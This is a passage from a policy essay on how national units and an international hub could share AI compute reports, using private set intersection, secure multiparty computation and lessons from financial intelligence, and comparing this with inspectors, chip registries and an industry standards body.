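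A group of providers modelled on JMLIT could help with the same problem. If the unit suspected that two customers belonged to one developer, it could give their names to vetted staff at the main providers, who would search for shared payment details, administrators and internet addresses. They might also find a third account unknown to the unit, as the banks did in the British defence case. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends also monitoring small accounts below the threshold for signs of splitting, and for foreign adversaries who rent compute for minor tasks so that they can use their own chips for training.

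The group could also make the reports easier to compare. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware work together to build larger sets of labelled examples for their classifiers. If the providers also agreed on common standards, a label such as "training, medium confidence" would mean roughly the same thing whichever company wrote it.

However, the providers would be sharing information about their customers with one another, which American competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what is allowed. There is also a commercial risk, because Google would gain a lot from learning that a rival developer had booked 30,000 chips for the spring. It would be safer for each provider to send its answers only to the unit, which could tell the others only what they needed for their own searches.

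## How could rival states compare compute reports without exposing secrets?

A national AI reporting unit could keep two compute providers from learning about each other's business because both would have to obey it. Two countries have no such authority above them, so they would have to trust a third party with their reports or find a way to compare the reports that requires very little trust.

In the earlier example, a developer splits a run of 10^26 operations among providers in three countries, say Norway, Japan and Brazil. The developer rents the chips through three companies with different names but doesn't hide that it owns them. Each provider reports its customer after about 29 days, so each country's unit holds one report with 67 days of the run left. The units could ask one another about their reports, match their lists in a protected form, or send every report to a central database.

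| | Requests between units | Private matching | Central database |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the units learn | The unit asked learns whom the other suspects and why; the unit asking gets whatever the other sends | That an owner on one list is also on another | Anything from a warning to every report, depending on the access rules |
| What the hub learns | At most, that two units are in contact | Almost nothing | Everything |
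| Time to link the three customers | Weeks or months | Minutes, plus a request for the details | The day the third report arrives |
| Worst likely leak | One case | A match, or much more if a member probes with guesses | Every country's reports |
| What it misses | Countries nobody thinks to ask | Amounts, and owners recorded differently | Reports that states hold back |

None of the three would work if the developer had hidden its ownership well enough to fool the providers.

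### Asking one another, or pooling everything

FIUs mostly rely on requests, which are slow. In the European Commission's *Assessing the framework for cooperation between Financial Intelligence Units* (2019), five of the EU units that responded took a week or less on average to answer a foreign request, and five took about a month. If a Norwegian analyst waited a month for Japan's answer and learned about Brazil only from that answer, she would hear from Brazil on about day 89 of a 96-day run. She might never ask Japan at all, because nothing in her own report points to it.

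A request also reveals information, because the Norwegian analyst has to tell Japan which company worries her and why. That is fine between friendly countries, but a rival could warn the company, or work out from a series of requests what Norway's analysts know and how they find it.

Units could volunteer their reports instead. EU law required FIUs to pass on information relevant to another member state, but the European Commission found that 16 countries sent fewer than 100 such disclosures through FIU.net in 2018 and that six sent none.

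A central database would remove the need to know whom to ask. Its software could group the three reports by owner, add up the operations and alert someone the same day. But the database would also be a prime target for spies, and one employee with the right access could copy all of it, as happened on a smaller scale with the FinCEN Files.

States would probably leave out whatever they most wanted to protect. Even the EU's FIUs opposed central filing when the European Commission asked about a single contact point for suspicious transaction reports, although banks and other reporting entities had mixed views and were open to it. The FIUs gave legal reasons, expected language problems and delays, and feared losing the trust they had built with firms in their own countries. Rival states are unlikely to pool reports about their leading AI companies when FIUs in countries that share a court and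 a parliament oppose pooling reports about suspected criminals.

### Why coded names are not enough

Matching lets states compare reports without pooling them. The simplest method is hashing, the one-way coding of names described earlier. Although a hash cannot be reversed, anyone who knows the possible names can hash each one and look for matches, which reveals the names in the reports.

Suppose the world has 300 million registered companies and a laptop can compute a million codes a second. Someone with a list of codes could compute the code for every company in five minutes and see which ones are on the list. It would be faster to try only the few thousand companies that could afford 10,000 AI chips.

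The units could mix a secret key into the function, so that a thief without the key couldn't test guesses about the names behind the codes. But all the units would need the same key to produce matching codes, so any member could still test guesses. Shorter codes, which several names share, don't help much either. They protect a person on a financial list because hundreds of other people have the same code, but if an AI laboratory shared its code with a few unrelated businesses, an analyst could probably tell which of them had rented the chips.

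*Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (Li, Ranbaduge and Ng, 2024) says that how well hashing protects data depends partly on the number of possible inputs, and that hashing alone may not be enough when the risks are high. Compute reports seem to be a clear case where it may not be enough.

### Private set intersection, step by step

Private set intersection is a stronger method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. Li and colleagues describe a version that uses school algebra and a special kind of encryption.

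Each unit first replaces every owner's name with a number, using a standard company code. Real numbers would be long, but suppose Norway's list is 3 and 7, and Japan's is 7 and 12.

1. Norway writes a formula that equals zero only for the numbers on its own list: f(x) = (x − 3)(x − 7) = x² − 10x + 21.
2. It encrypts the numbers 1, −10 and 21 and sends them to Japan. The encryption is homomorphic, which means that Japan can do arithmetic with the numbers but can't read them.
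3. For each number d on its own list, Japan picks a secret random number r and computes r × f(d) + d, still in encrypted form. For 7, the formula gives zero, so the result is 7 whatever r is. For 12, the formula gives 45, so if r is 913 the result is 41,097.
4. Norway decrypts the results. It recognises 7 from its own list. The other result means nothing to it.

In a real system the arithmetic wraps around at a huge number, like the hours on a clock, so Norway can't work back from the second result to 12. Norway learns that Japan also has a report on owner 7, but Japan doesn't learn what Norway has. The two could then swap roles and run the procedure again. Each can also tell how long the other's list is unless they pad the lists with dummy entries.

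This improves on hashing because Norway can't keep Japan's list and test guesses against it. But Norway can still put guesses on its own list. Li and colleagues warn that an adversary who repeats the procedure can recover the other side's entire dataset. With compute reports, one attempt might be enough, since a list of 5,000 large technology companies would probably include nearly every customer worth knowing about.

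The units could limit the number and size of the lists each one submits. They could also require the compute provider to sign each entry digitally, so that a unit could match only companies that somebody had reported to it. This would work less well where the government controls the provider. Li and colleagues mention another defence, adding some random error to the results, though this would cause a few false or missing matches.

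Encryption cannot make a state submit an honest list. This version of the method assumes that both sides follow the steps, though stronger versions can catch some kinds of cheating during the calculation. But if Japan leaves a company off its list, Norway sees no match and cannot tell why.

### Adding up the compute

The units learn from a match that their customers share an owner, but not whether the owner has used 3 × 10^25 operations or 10^26, which they need to know. They can compute the total with or without exchanging their figures.

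Each unit splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one, and sends one to each of the other two units. It then adds up the three pieces it holds and announces the total. Here is a hypothetical example in units of 10^24 operations.

| | Piece held by Norway | Piece held by Japan | Piece held by Brazil | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Norway's figure | 43 | 50 | −60 | 33 |
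| Japan's figure | 71 | 10 | −48 | 33 |
| Brazil's figure | −20 | 49 | 5 | 34 |
| Sum each unit announces | 94 | 109 | −103 | 100 |

Everyone learns that the total is 100, or 10^26 operations. Japan has seen one piece of Norway's figure, the number 50, but that piece could belong to any figure.

The total can reveal individual countries' figures. If Norway and Japan share their figures with each other, they can subtract them from 100 to get Brazil's. With only two countries, each can work out the other's figure alone. It would be safer to reveal only whether the total exceeds an agreed threshold. This method belongs to a family called secure multiparty computation, which Li and colleagues explain can handle any calculation the parties agree on in advance. They also describe an Estonian trial in which banks spread their data over three trusted hosts for joint calculations. A dishonest unit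 could still repeat the test with different figures of its own until the answer changed, and so work out the others' combined figure. To prevent this, each unit would have to commit to its figure before the first test.

The total can be misleading even if the reports are added up exactly. If Japan's provider didn't measure how busy the chips were, it could report only the ceiling of 83, and the total would come to 150. If a Norwegian provider had rented its chips from a Japanese one, both might report the same operations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) work through this problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three subsidiaries of one large company may also be doing unrelated work. A total above the threshold is therefore a reason to ask the owner what it is doing, and the units would have to agree on who asks.

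### What finance has tested

The most detailed test in finance is *Project Aurora* (2023), by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. It simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies in six countries, with 29 financial institutions. The simulated data included laundering schemes, including chains of transfers through many accounts and cash deposits split to stay below reporting thresholds. The project then compared four ways for the institutions to work together, using machine learning to look for launderers.

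| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pool payments within each country | about 60% | similar to the best |
| Pool payments across all six countries | about 75% | about 80% |
| Pool within each country, and share only what the software learns across borders | about 70% | over 75% |
| Pool nothing, and share only what the software learns | slightly under 70% | about 40% |

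The false alarm figures are relative to separate institutions that use fixed rules, as many banks do. The best arrangement found about three times as many launderers as those institutions. Part of that gain must come from replacing fixed rules with machine learning, which a bank could do by itself. The difference between the first two rows, about 15 percentage points, is a better estimate of what international pooling adds.

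The method in the third row is probably the most relevant to rival states. It captured about two-thirds of those 15 points without moving any payment data across a border. But each country could still see only the part of a laundering network within its borders, and someone investigating a training run split across countries would need to see the connections between them.

The researchers had hoped to encrypt all the data in a form that still allowed calculations, but the encrypted payments were too large to process, even with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. They instead encrypted the account details and added random noise to the payments. BIS warns that data protected this way may still be traceable to people. It didn't test private set intersection.

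Aurora's data was also unrealistically tidy. Every institution used the same format, no fields were missing, and no laundering scheme lasted more than 14 days. According to BIS's *Project Aurora* page, the second phase is supposed to include tests in real conditions, and in July 2025 the bank was still collecting case studies for it. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, reported a similar experiment with 13 institutions and ten million artificial transactions. A model trained across the institutions caught twice as many known frauds as one trained at a single institution. Swift planned to use real transactions next.

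These experiments look for suspicious patterns in millions of payments. A few hundred compute reports a year would be far too few to train software to find such patterns, but they would be much easier to encrypt and match.

A trial by Mastercard is closer to what a hub would do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *PETs Use Case* (2025) describes the system. An institution encrypts an account number and sends it to a hub, which forwards it to institutions in other countries. They check it against their own fraud scores without being able to read it. The hub combines their encrypted answers, and the institution that asked gets a single "true" or "false". If the answer is "true", it learns that some institution considers the account risky, but not which one or in which country.

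Lawyers advising Mastercard thought that a combined answer wouldn't break Singapore's bank secrecy law, but that one revealing a customer's link to a particular bank probably would. A combined answer could also let a government avoid revealing that it hosts a certain developer. But the system is slow and difficult to build, and each new kind of question has to be developed separately. For compute reports, it might also hide too much. The Norwegian analyst would learn that her customer's owner was active somewhere else, but she wouldn't know whom to ask, and the unit holding the other report wouldn't know there had been a match.

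Governments use simpler matching in real investigations. FCInet, which grew out of a 2015 OECD meeting of heads of tax crime investigation, connects investigators without a central database. Pairs of agencies exchange coded lists, much as FIU.net's members do. According to the legal study *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations*, the matching has a deliberate margin of error, so a match is very likely, but not certain, to be real.

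FIU.net has offered this kind of matching since April 2014, but its members were slow to take it up. Only 15 FIUs were using it in February 2017, and 18 that December, after Europol had encouraged them. *FIU.net goes live, sharing fincrime info among EU states* (O'Donoghue, 2025) reports that an upgraded version went live in February 2025. The slow early uptake suggests that units need to make matching part of their daily routine, as well as have technology that works.

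### Why a compute report is harder to share

Nearly every government has made money laundering a crime, and most don't want to protect launderers. When Poland's FIU sends Rwanda a report about a suspected launderer, Poland usually loses nothing. A compute report, by contrast, is normally about a lawful customer, who may be a company that the government regards as a national asset or part of the government itself.

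Even a short compute report can reveal secrets. A competitor who read "10,000 chips for 96 days" could estimate the size of the next model and perhaps its release date. A military could learn how much computing power an adversary's army had rented, and could use a data centre's address to target it with a missile. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns that basic facts such as a data centre's location or capacity could leak other strategic secrets. Checking what the chips actually did can require access to a developer's code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that in some futures such information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

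Rival states also have no shared AI offence to investigate. An FIU can ask a foreign counterpart for help because both countries prohibit money laundering and have agreed to pursue it together. If Norway asked a rival about a large training run, the rival could reply, perhaps correctly, that its company had broken no law and that the question looked like industrial espionage.

Supporters of a hub can answer that the units need to share only parts of their reports. The units could match only the owner, the period and the approximate amount of compute, leaving out the address, chip type and purpose of the work. They could wait until three months after a run ended before sharing information about it. They could also publish national totals instead of figures for each customer, and require the sender's consent before anyone passed on shared information.

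These measures help, but each has a drawback. If the units report amounts only in broad bands, such as 10^25 to 10^26 operations, three reports in that band could add up to anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, so nobody could tell whether the total was above 10^26. After a three-month delay, nobody could intervene in a dangerous run, though the reports could still reassure other countries that no giant project had gone unmentioned. A national total hides very little if the country has only two large developers, since each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. A consent rule protects a secret only as long as the recipient's government respects it, as the Colombian case showed in finance.

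A match also reveals information in itself. If an American unit and a Chinese one find that they both have a report on the same owner, each learns that the company rents computing power in the other's territory. Military work is harder to handle because governments would almost certainly insist on leaving it out, and a government could then describe any project it wanted to hide as military.

A state could also store another's encrypted lists and try to break the encryption years later. Li and colleagues note that researchers consider a newer family of methods, based on mathematical structures called lattices, central to encryption that would withstand quantum computers. A hub should probably use these methods from the start and still delete old lists.

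Matching reports first and then making an ordinary request for details seems the best arrangement for countries that are wary of each other. A unit would reveal details only about the few customers that matched, and could still refuse the request. Close allies might reasonably go further and pool some of their reports.

### What a hub would need

The financial system and the problems above suggest eight requirements:

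- The members need a shared purpose, such as finding owners whose total use exceeds 10^26 operations, and the same definitions of an operation, a customer and a reporting period.
- Each unit needs a legal right to receive compute reports and to use them in foreign matching.
- Reports need a common format and a common customer code. BIS favours the legal entity identifier, a standard code for companies, in payment messages, and the same code would avoid many problems with spelling.
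- The units must be independent enough that a trade ministry or an army can't read what they receive.
- The hub needs software that every member can inspect, along with limits on searches and a record of who made them.
- Members must agree not to use the information for trade policy, sanctions or military targeting. The Egmont Group already requires FIUs to protect foreign information at least as well as their own.
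- Someone has to pay for maintenance as well as for the launch.
- There must be penalties milder than expulsion.

States can easily overlook the legal right to share because exchanges can begin without it. The European Commission asked member states how they met EU data protection rules when their FIUs sent information outside the EU. Of the 24 that replied, 20 couldn't explain how the transfers were regulated or justified, even though the FIUs had been making them for years. The Commission also argued that international agreements in this field were largely a matter for the EU rather than its members. If the same were true of compute reports, France or Poland might not be able to join a hub alone, and the EU would have to join on behalf of all its members.

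FIU.net is also a warning about funding. The European Commission co-financed it until 2015, and Europol took it over partly to give it a regular budget. By 2019 it still needed an upgrade and kept breaking down. Four FIUs were using the Egmont Secure Web as an alternative, even for messages within the EU. If members of an AI hub also went back to ordinary requests, they would lose the ability to find connections nobody had suspected.

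Penalties are difficult because the other members need the offender's reports to see what happens in its data centres, and they would lose those reports if they expelled it for misusing a match. They could instead suspend its right to search for six months while still requiring it to submit its lists, or cut the number of searches it may make. They could also publish its name, which the Egmont Group avoids doing in its compliance reviews. A country that cannot search might well stop submitting lists too, so the first penalties should be short.

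The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme with a stronger incentive to join. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would check the notice before renting out the chips. Participating countries could then restrict large-scale computing power to certified developers from member countries, which would give companies a good reason to want their governments to join. But this would be a licensing system, which is much more than an exchange of reports, and countries left outside would probably see it as a cartel.

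### Who could start it, and where

No country can join such a hub yet, because none appears to require compute providers to report their customers' large training runs. A few governments would first have to pass similar reporting laws. They could then run a small trial, comparing the previous year's reports once a quarter to see whether the same owners appeared in more than one country's reports. Old reports are less sensitive, and the trial would show at fairly low cost how often large customers use providers in several countries. The governments could stop there if this almost never happened.

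Three members would be better than two, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. A large group isn't necessary. FCInet works through pairs of agencies, and the Egmont Group began with 13 units. The EU would be a natural founding member, since it already receives notices from developers and has a legal route for sharing confidential information. Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea might also be willing to join. Countries that host data centres for foreign customers, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, would be more valuable members than the size of their own AI industries suggests, since a developer trying to avoid reporting might well go there.

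Several existing organisations could act as host, though none fits very well. The Egmont Group has a secure channel and decades of experience, but its members deal with financial crime and know little about AI chips. The OECD already collects answers from AI companies and helped to start FCInet, but China isn't a member and might see it as a club of rich countries. Almost every country belongs to the UN, which could make agreement on strict rules very slow. The network of AI safety institutes has the right technical staff but no mandatory reports to compare. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, but foreign companies might not want a regulator that can fine them to hold their data.

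The choice of host would matter much less if the hub only forwarded encrypted messages, since the host would have almost nothing to steal. For more sensitive calculations, the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. It also mentions confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run agreed code on data that neither reveals to the other. The board warns that this is unlikely to withstand every attack by a state.

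### If the United States or China stays out

Suppose Norway and Japan join and Brazil doesn't. The two members find a match and add up their figures, but the total is only 6.6 × 10^25, so the developer appears to be well below 10^26. If Japan stays out too, Norway has nothing to compare its report with. A developer that knows which countries are members can choose providers in countries that aren't. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects developers to rent data centres in other jurisdictions to get around some forms of verification.

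The hub would be weakened most if the United States stayed out, because American companies own the largest cloud services and train many of the largest models. Members could still require reports from an American provider's data centres on their own territory, in Frankfurt or Tokyo for example, but they couldn't see what its customers did in the United States. If China stayed out, members would still learn about Chinese companies that rented chips from them, but not about work inside China. In both cases the hub would be useful mainly for finding projects spread among its members, and it couldn't give a reliable picture of the world's most powerful AI systems.

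A smaller hub might still be worth having if it were cheap. Its members would already have tested the software and settled the definitions, which would save time if a crisis persuaded the larger powers to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 2001 led to relatively quick cooperation, in the first case even between bitter rivals.

Washington and Beijing could also exchange much simpler reports, such as notices of each country's largest civilian training runs a few months after they end. Each would compare the other's notices with what its own intelligence services had found. A match would build a little trust, but if a run were missing, the country that spotted the omission might not want to say so, because it would have to reveal how it knew.

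## Would inspectors, a registry or an industry body do the job better?

Most people who recommend finance as a model for AI want to copy the FATF's standards and assessments, and few discuss how national units exchange information through the Egmont Group.

### What the advocates of finance propose

Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, argues that AI has more in common with banking than with nuclear weapons. Governments ran nuclear weapons programmes in identifiable facilities, and rivals could verify tests. Private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure already spread around the world. Like AI companies, banks compete across borders, and none can contain terrorist financing alone. In her view, the FATF changed behaviour without decades of treaty ratification because it put duties on both governments and firms, and its coalition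 was wide enough to make evasion costly.

She wants governments to start with broad norms on risks that almost everyone accepts, and to turn these into criteria based on results rather than technical methods. Panels of public and private experts would assess companies as well as states. Those that met the criteria would gain trust, market access and cooperation, and the others would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but thinks only a broader coalition such as the G20 could keep up the pressure.

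Wagman's proposal is roughly the FATF, but it would assess companies as well as countries. Although Wagman once headed Israel's FIU, her proposal doesn't include reports on customers, national units to receive them, or information exchange between those units. A panel of experts might notice that a company's safety work was poor, but it would be unlikely to learn that an unknown customer had rented 10,000 chips soon after it happened.

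Shankar comes closer to copying FIUs in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, which he wrote in 2024 for the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit. The FATF began as a G7 project and now includes China, and he hopes the G7's work on AI can spread in the same way. He credits cooperation among national FIUs with giving the FATF's principles "teeth", and wants AI safety institutes to learn from it. But he doesn't specify which reports the institutes would receive from firms or send to one another. The institutes mostly have what companies choose to show them, whereas FIUs had millions of bank reports.

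Shankar also explains why the FATF's main penalty would be hard to copy. Countries fear its lists because being listed can reduce the flow of money into their economies. The AI equivalent might limit a country's access to advanced models or cloud services, but the G7 would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection.

### International inspectors

The usual alternative is an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Wagman's point about private companies doesn't rule out this model, since much of the IAEA's work concerns civilian power plants.

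Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and their computing clusters. He argues that training the largest models requires a great deal of hardware and power. If past trends continued, a training run in 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, which only a few companies could afford. The AI chip supply chain also has fewer manufacturers than the nuclear one. Each item on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

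Inspectors can check claims that the reader of a report has to take on trust. Belfield suggests that they could examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment, which would reveal little about the developer's work. They would need to check only a small share of the chips. If someone had tampered with 100 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre, inspectors who picked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

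*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and finds that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits: software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and governments don't agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Belfield replies that inspectors would monitor the training hardware rather than the software, and that tests of new models would supply evidence about the dangers. Monitoring hardware works for a large training run but not for the finished model, which a thief can copy onto other machines.

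The slow pace of nuclear diplomacy is a harder objection to answer. The IAEA started in 1957, but states didn't settle on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control for years. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a verification scheme for biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies would have the same fear. Belfield himself thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely than a universal one.

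### A registry of chips

A registry would record who owns each advanced chip, from the factory to the scrapyard. Belfield thinks it could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible, so every seller would have a reason to check its buyers.

Officials could also test whether a chip was at its registered location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip was 8,000 kilometres further away than its owner claimed, its reply would arrive at least 80 milliseconds late, and the owner could not speed up the signal.

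A chip registry covers developers that own their chips, which compute reports miss unless those developers report on themselves. But the registry shows only what developers could do with their chips, and it leaves out customers who rent chips. It would also leave out chips that China makes for itself unless China joined.

Belfield would use the registry to enforce a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would export advanced chips only to countries whose AI safeguards the international agency had approved. Stockpiling wouldn't protect a country for long, because chips go out of date within a few years. The agreement would therefore have the economic force that Shankar found missing. It would also encourage smuggling, and countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent rules written by the chip-makers' governments. Hatz gives a cautionary example from 1946, when the United States proposed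 international control of nuclear technology. According to one of the works she reviews, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose extending a system of standards, licensing and liability for civilian AI to the global level. According to Belfield, their plan would have an international organisation certify jurisdictions, whereas the agency he proposes would monitor projects. They base their plan on the FATF and the UN bodies for civil aviation and shipping, among others. In aviation, for example, international auditors check whether a country supervises its airlines properly, and that country's own inspectors check the individual aircraft.

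Governments might accept certification of their AI regulation more readily than foreign inspectors in their data centres. A certifying body could also be fairly small, and it wouldn't need to hold companies' secrets. But a country can have good laws and a competent regulator and still miss a training run. The certificate also needs to carry some consequence. Belfield points out that the aviation, shipping and financial bodies have no equivalent of the nuclear treaty that restricts exports.

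A certifier could check that each national AI reporting unit is independent and keeps foreign information safe, a job the reporting hub would otherwise have to do itself.

### An industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers under government oversight and is funded by them. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* sets out his plan, in which leading developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

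The body would choose which models to test by their benchmark scores rather than their training compute. This is an advantage over compute reports because a small model that turned out to be good at hacking could still qualify. The industry also has most of the people who know how to run such tests, and the money to pay them. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted something stronger: a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, preferred independent standards and audits to a regulator controlled by the White House.

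The Trump administration drafted an order to create such a body, but the effort stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a standards body with its rivals (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight of the body, which is to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They now plan to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

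According to 李's Chinese summary of the American reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would set rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors and support outside testing. Common rules for incident reports would help governments compare them. But the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models.

Critics doubt that an industry body would be strict with the companies that fund it. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but says it can't replace public oversight. Kahn gives the example of FINRA, which gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. A consulting firm found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. The firm isn't neutral,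 because it advises lawyers who bring securities cases, but FINRA's decision to label none does look lenient.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. Nguyen used to be the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. The body's test results could be dangerous too, because a thief who learned that a model can help design a weapon would know which model to steal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing only general ratings, giving detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classifying the most dangerous details.

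Those precautions would limit leaks through ordinary disclosure, but the body would still need access to the models, while a reporting hub could work with only encrypted lists.

### Three ways to hide a training run

Carnegie Endowment (2024) complained that people often list institutional models for AI but seldom examine whether they fit. One way to check is to ask who is hiding something from whom. The table assumes that each arrangement is in place and works as its supporters intend. Nobody seems to have tested the arrangements against one another, so the table's entries are judgements.

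| | A firm hides from its own government | A government hides its own project | A firm moves to a country that doesn't report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from compute providers | Strong if the firm rents chips, weak if it owns them | Very weak, unless the government rents abroad | Weak |
| International inspectors | Useful at known sites | Useful at sites they may enter | Useful only if the new host admits them |
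| Chip registry | Shows chips the firm owns | Shows imported chips, but not home-made or smuggled ones | Shows large shipments to the new host |
| Certified countries | Indirect | Weak | Strong if others penalise the host |
| Industry body | Weak before release | Very weak | Strong if the firm wants to sell in the United States |

Private reporting works best for catching a firm that hides from its own government. The firm's computing provider has the billing records, is legally required to report, and usually has no reason to keep its customer's secret. An industry body would depend on the firm to submit its model, and a certifier might visit the country only once in several years. But if the firm trains in its own data centre, the registry and an inspection are much better than a report the firm writes about itself.

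Reporting is least effective against a government that hides its own project, because the reports go to that same government. It can exempt military work, order a provider to keep quiet, or leave an entry off the list it submits to a hub. A foreign provider might expose the project if the government rented chips abroad through a front company, but a careful government would avoid doing so.

The alternatives also struggle with this case. Kahn points out that a model built only for a country's own military would never need approval for the American market. The proposal by Trager and colleagues concerns civilian AI. Inspectors do better in principle, but they need to know where to go. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Chip records could at least show that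 a government had imported far more chips than its known data centres could hold. If a government made its own chips, other countries would have to rely mainly on satellites, spies and defectors.

A firm that moves abroad may end up in what Belfield calls a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Its former provider's reports would show only that it had stopped renting. Certification works better because it might force the host to choose between one customer and its own supply of chips. A registry would help too, since a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 of the chips in the earlier examples, and sellers would notice an order of that size from a small country. If the firm later wanted American customers, a mandatory version of Hassabis's tests would apply wherever it had trained the model, but the tests would not cover a model it kept for itself.

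### Why not simply ask the developers?

Belfield expects international rules for the largest models to concern only 5 to 10 companies. The US Commerce Department expected its proposed reporting rule, since abandoned, to affect at most 15. An official could call each company once a month and would probably learn more than from a cloud provider's report. A national unit with its own analysts and an encrypted channel for sharing information with foreign counterparts looks excessive by comparison.

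This objection seems largely right for well-known companies that answer honestly. A provider's report would give the official a second figure to compare with the developer's, which is useful but may not justify a new agency.

The better reason to collect reports is to find users the official wouldn't think to ask. At $3 per chip per hour, 32,000 chips for 90 days cost about $210 million, which few organisations can afford. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, as the estimates cited earlier suggest, the same result would take about 1,200 chips and $8 million three years later. Thousands of businesses and some criminal groups could pay that. An official couldn't ring them all and wouldn't know which to ring. A threshold that rose with the frontier would keep the list short but leave these smaller users unwatched.

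Officials also can't simply ask foreign companies. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models sooner than many people had expected. According to Kahn, observers speculated that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of American models, or had used Nvidia chips that export controls were supposed to keep out of China. Moonshot had no duty to explain itself to Washington, and many Americans wouldn't have believed its explanation. If it had rented chips in a country with a reporting law, the provider's report could have answered part of the question, but only a Chinese report could have done so if the model was trained entirely in China.

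### Using reports to guide inspectors

These arrangements can be combined. Hatz finds that many scholars expect several overlapping bodies rather than a single agency, and that some propose hybrids that borrow functions from different institutions. Belfield's plan includes usage reports from the largest data centres, and inspectors would check that their findings match those reports.

Suppose a registry shows that a developer has bought 50,000 chips, but its reported data centres contain only 42,000. The missing 8,000 could perform about 10^26 operations in a year. The developer might have resold them or left them in boxes, so the national unit would first ask the developer where they are. If the answer were unconvincing, inspectors could visit the warehouse or look for an unreported building. Inspectors who visited only the reported data centres might have found nothing wrong.

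A report from a cloud provider can guide inspectors in a similar way. If the provider labels a job "customer service" but the job's power use looks like training, an inspector has a reason to examine that cluster first. She can then tell the unit whether the label was wrong. That feedback, which is better than banks usually get, would help providers improve their software.

A country will hesitate to share a report if doing so might bring foreign inspectors to its own data centres. Finance avoids much of this problem because FIUs handle cases and the FATF assesses countries. An AI reporting system could divide the work in the same way. National units would exchange reports in confidence, each country's own inspectors would follow them up, and an international body would check only that the units and inspectors were doing their jobs.

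That division would suit friendly countries looking for evasive firms, but it would leave each government to inspect itself. Rivals worried about one another's secret projects would need an agreement that let foreign inspectors in. One of the nuclear histories that Hatz reviews concludes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in limiting the spread of weapons. It describes a similar agreement on AI as doubtful until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.
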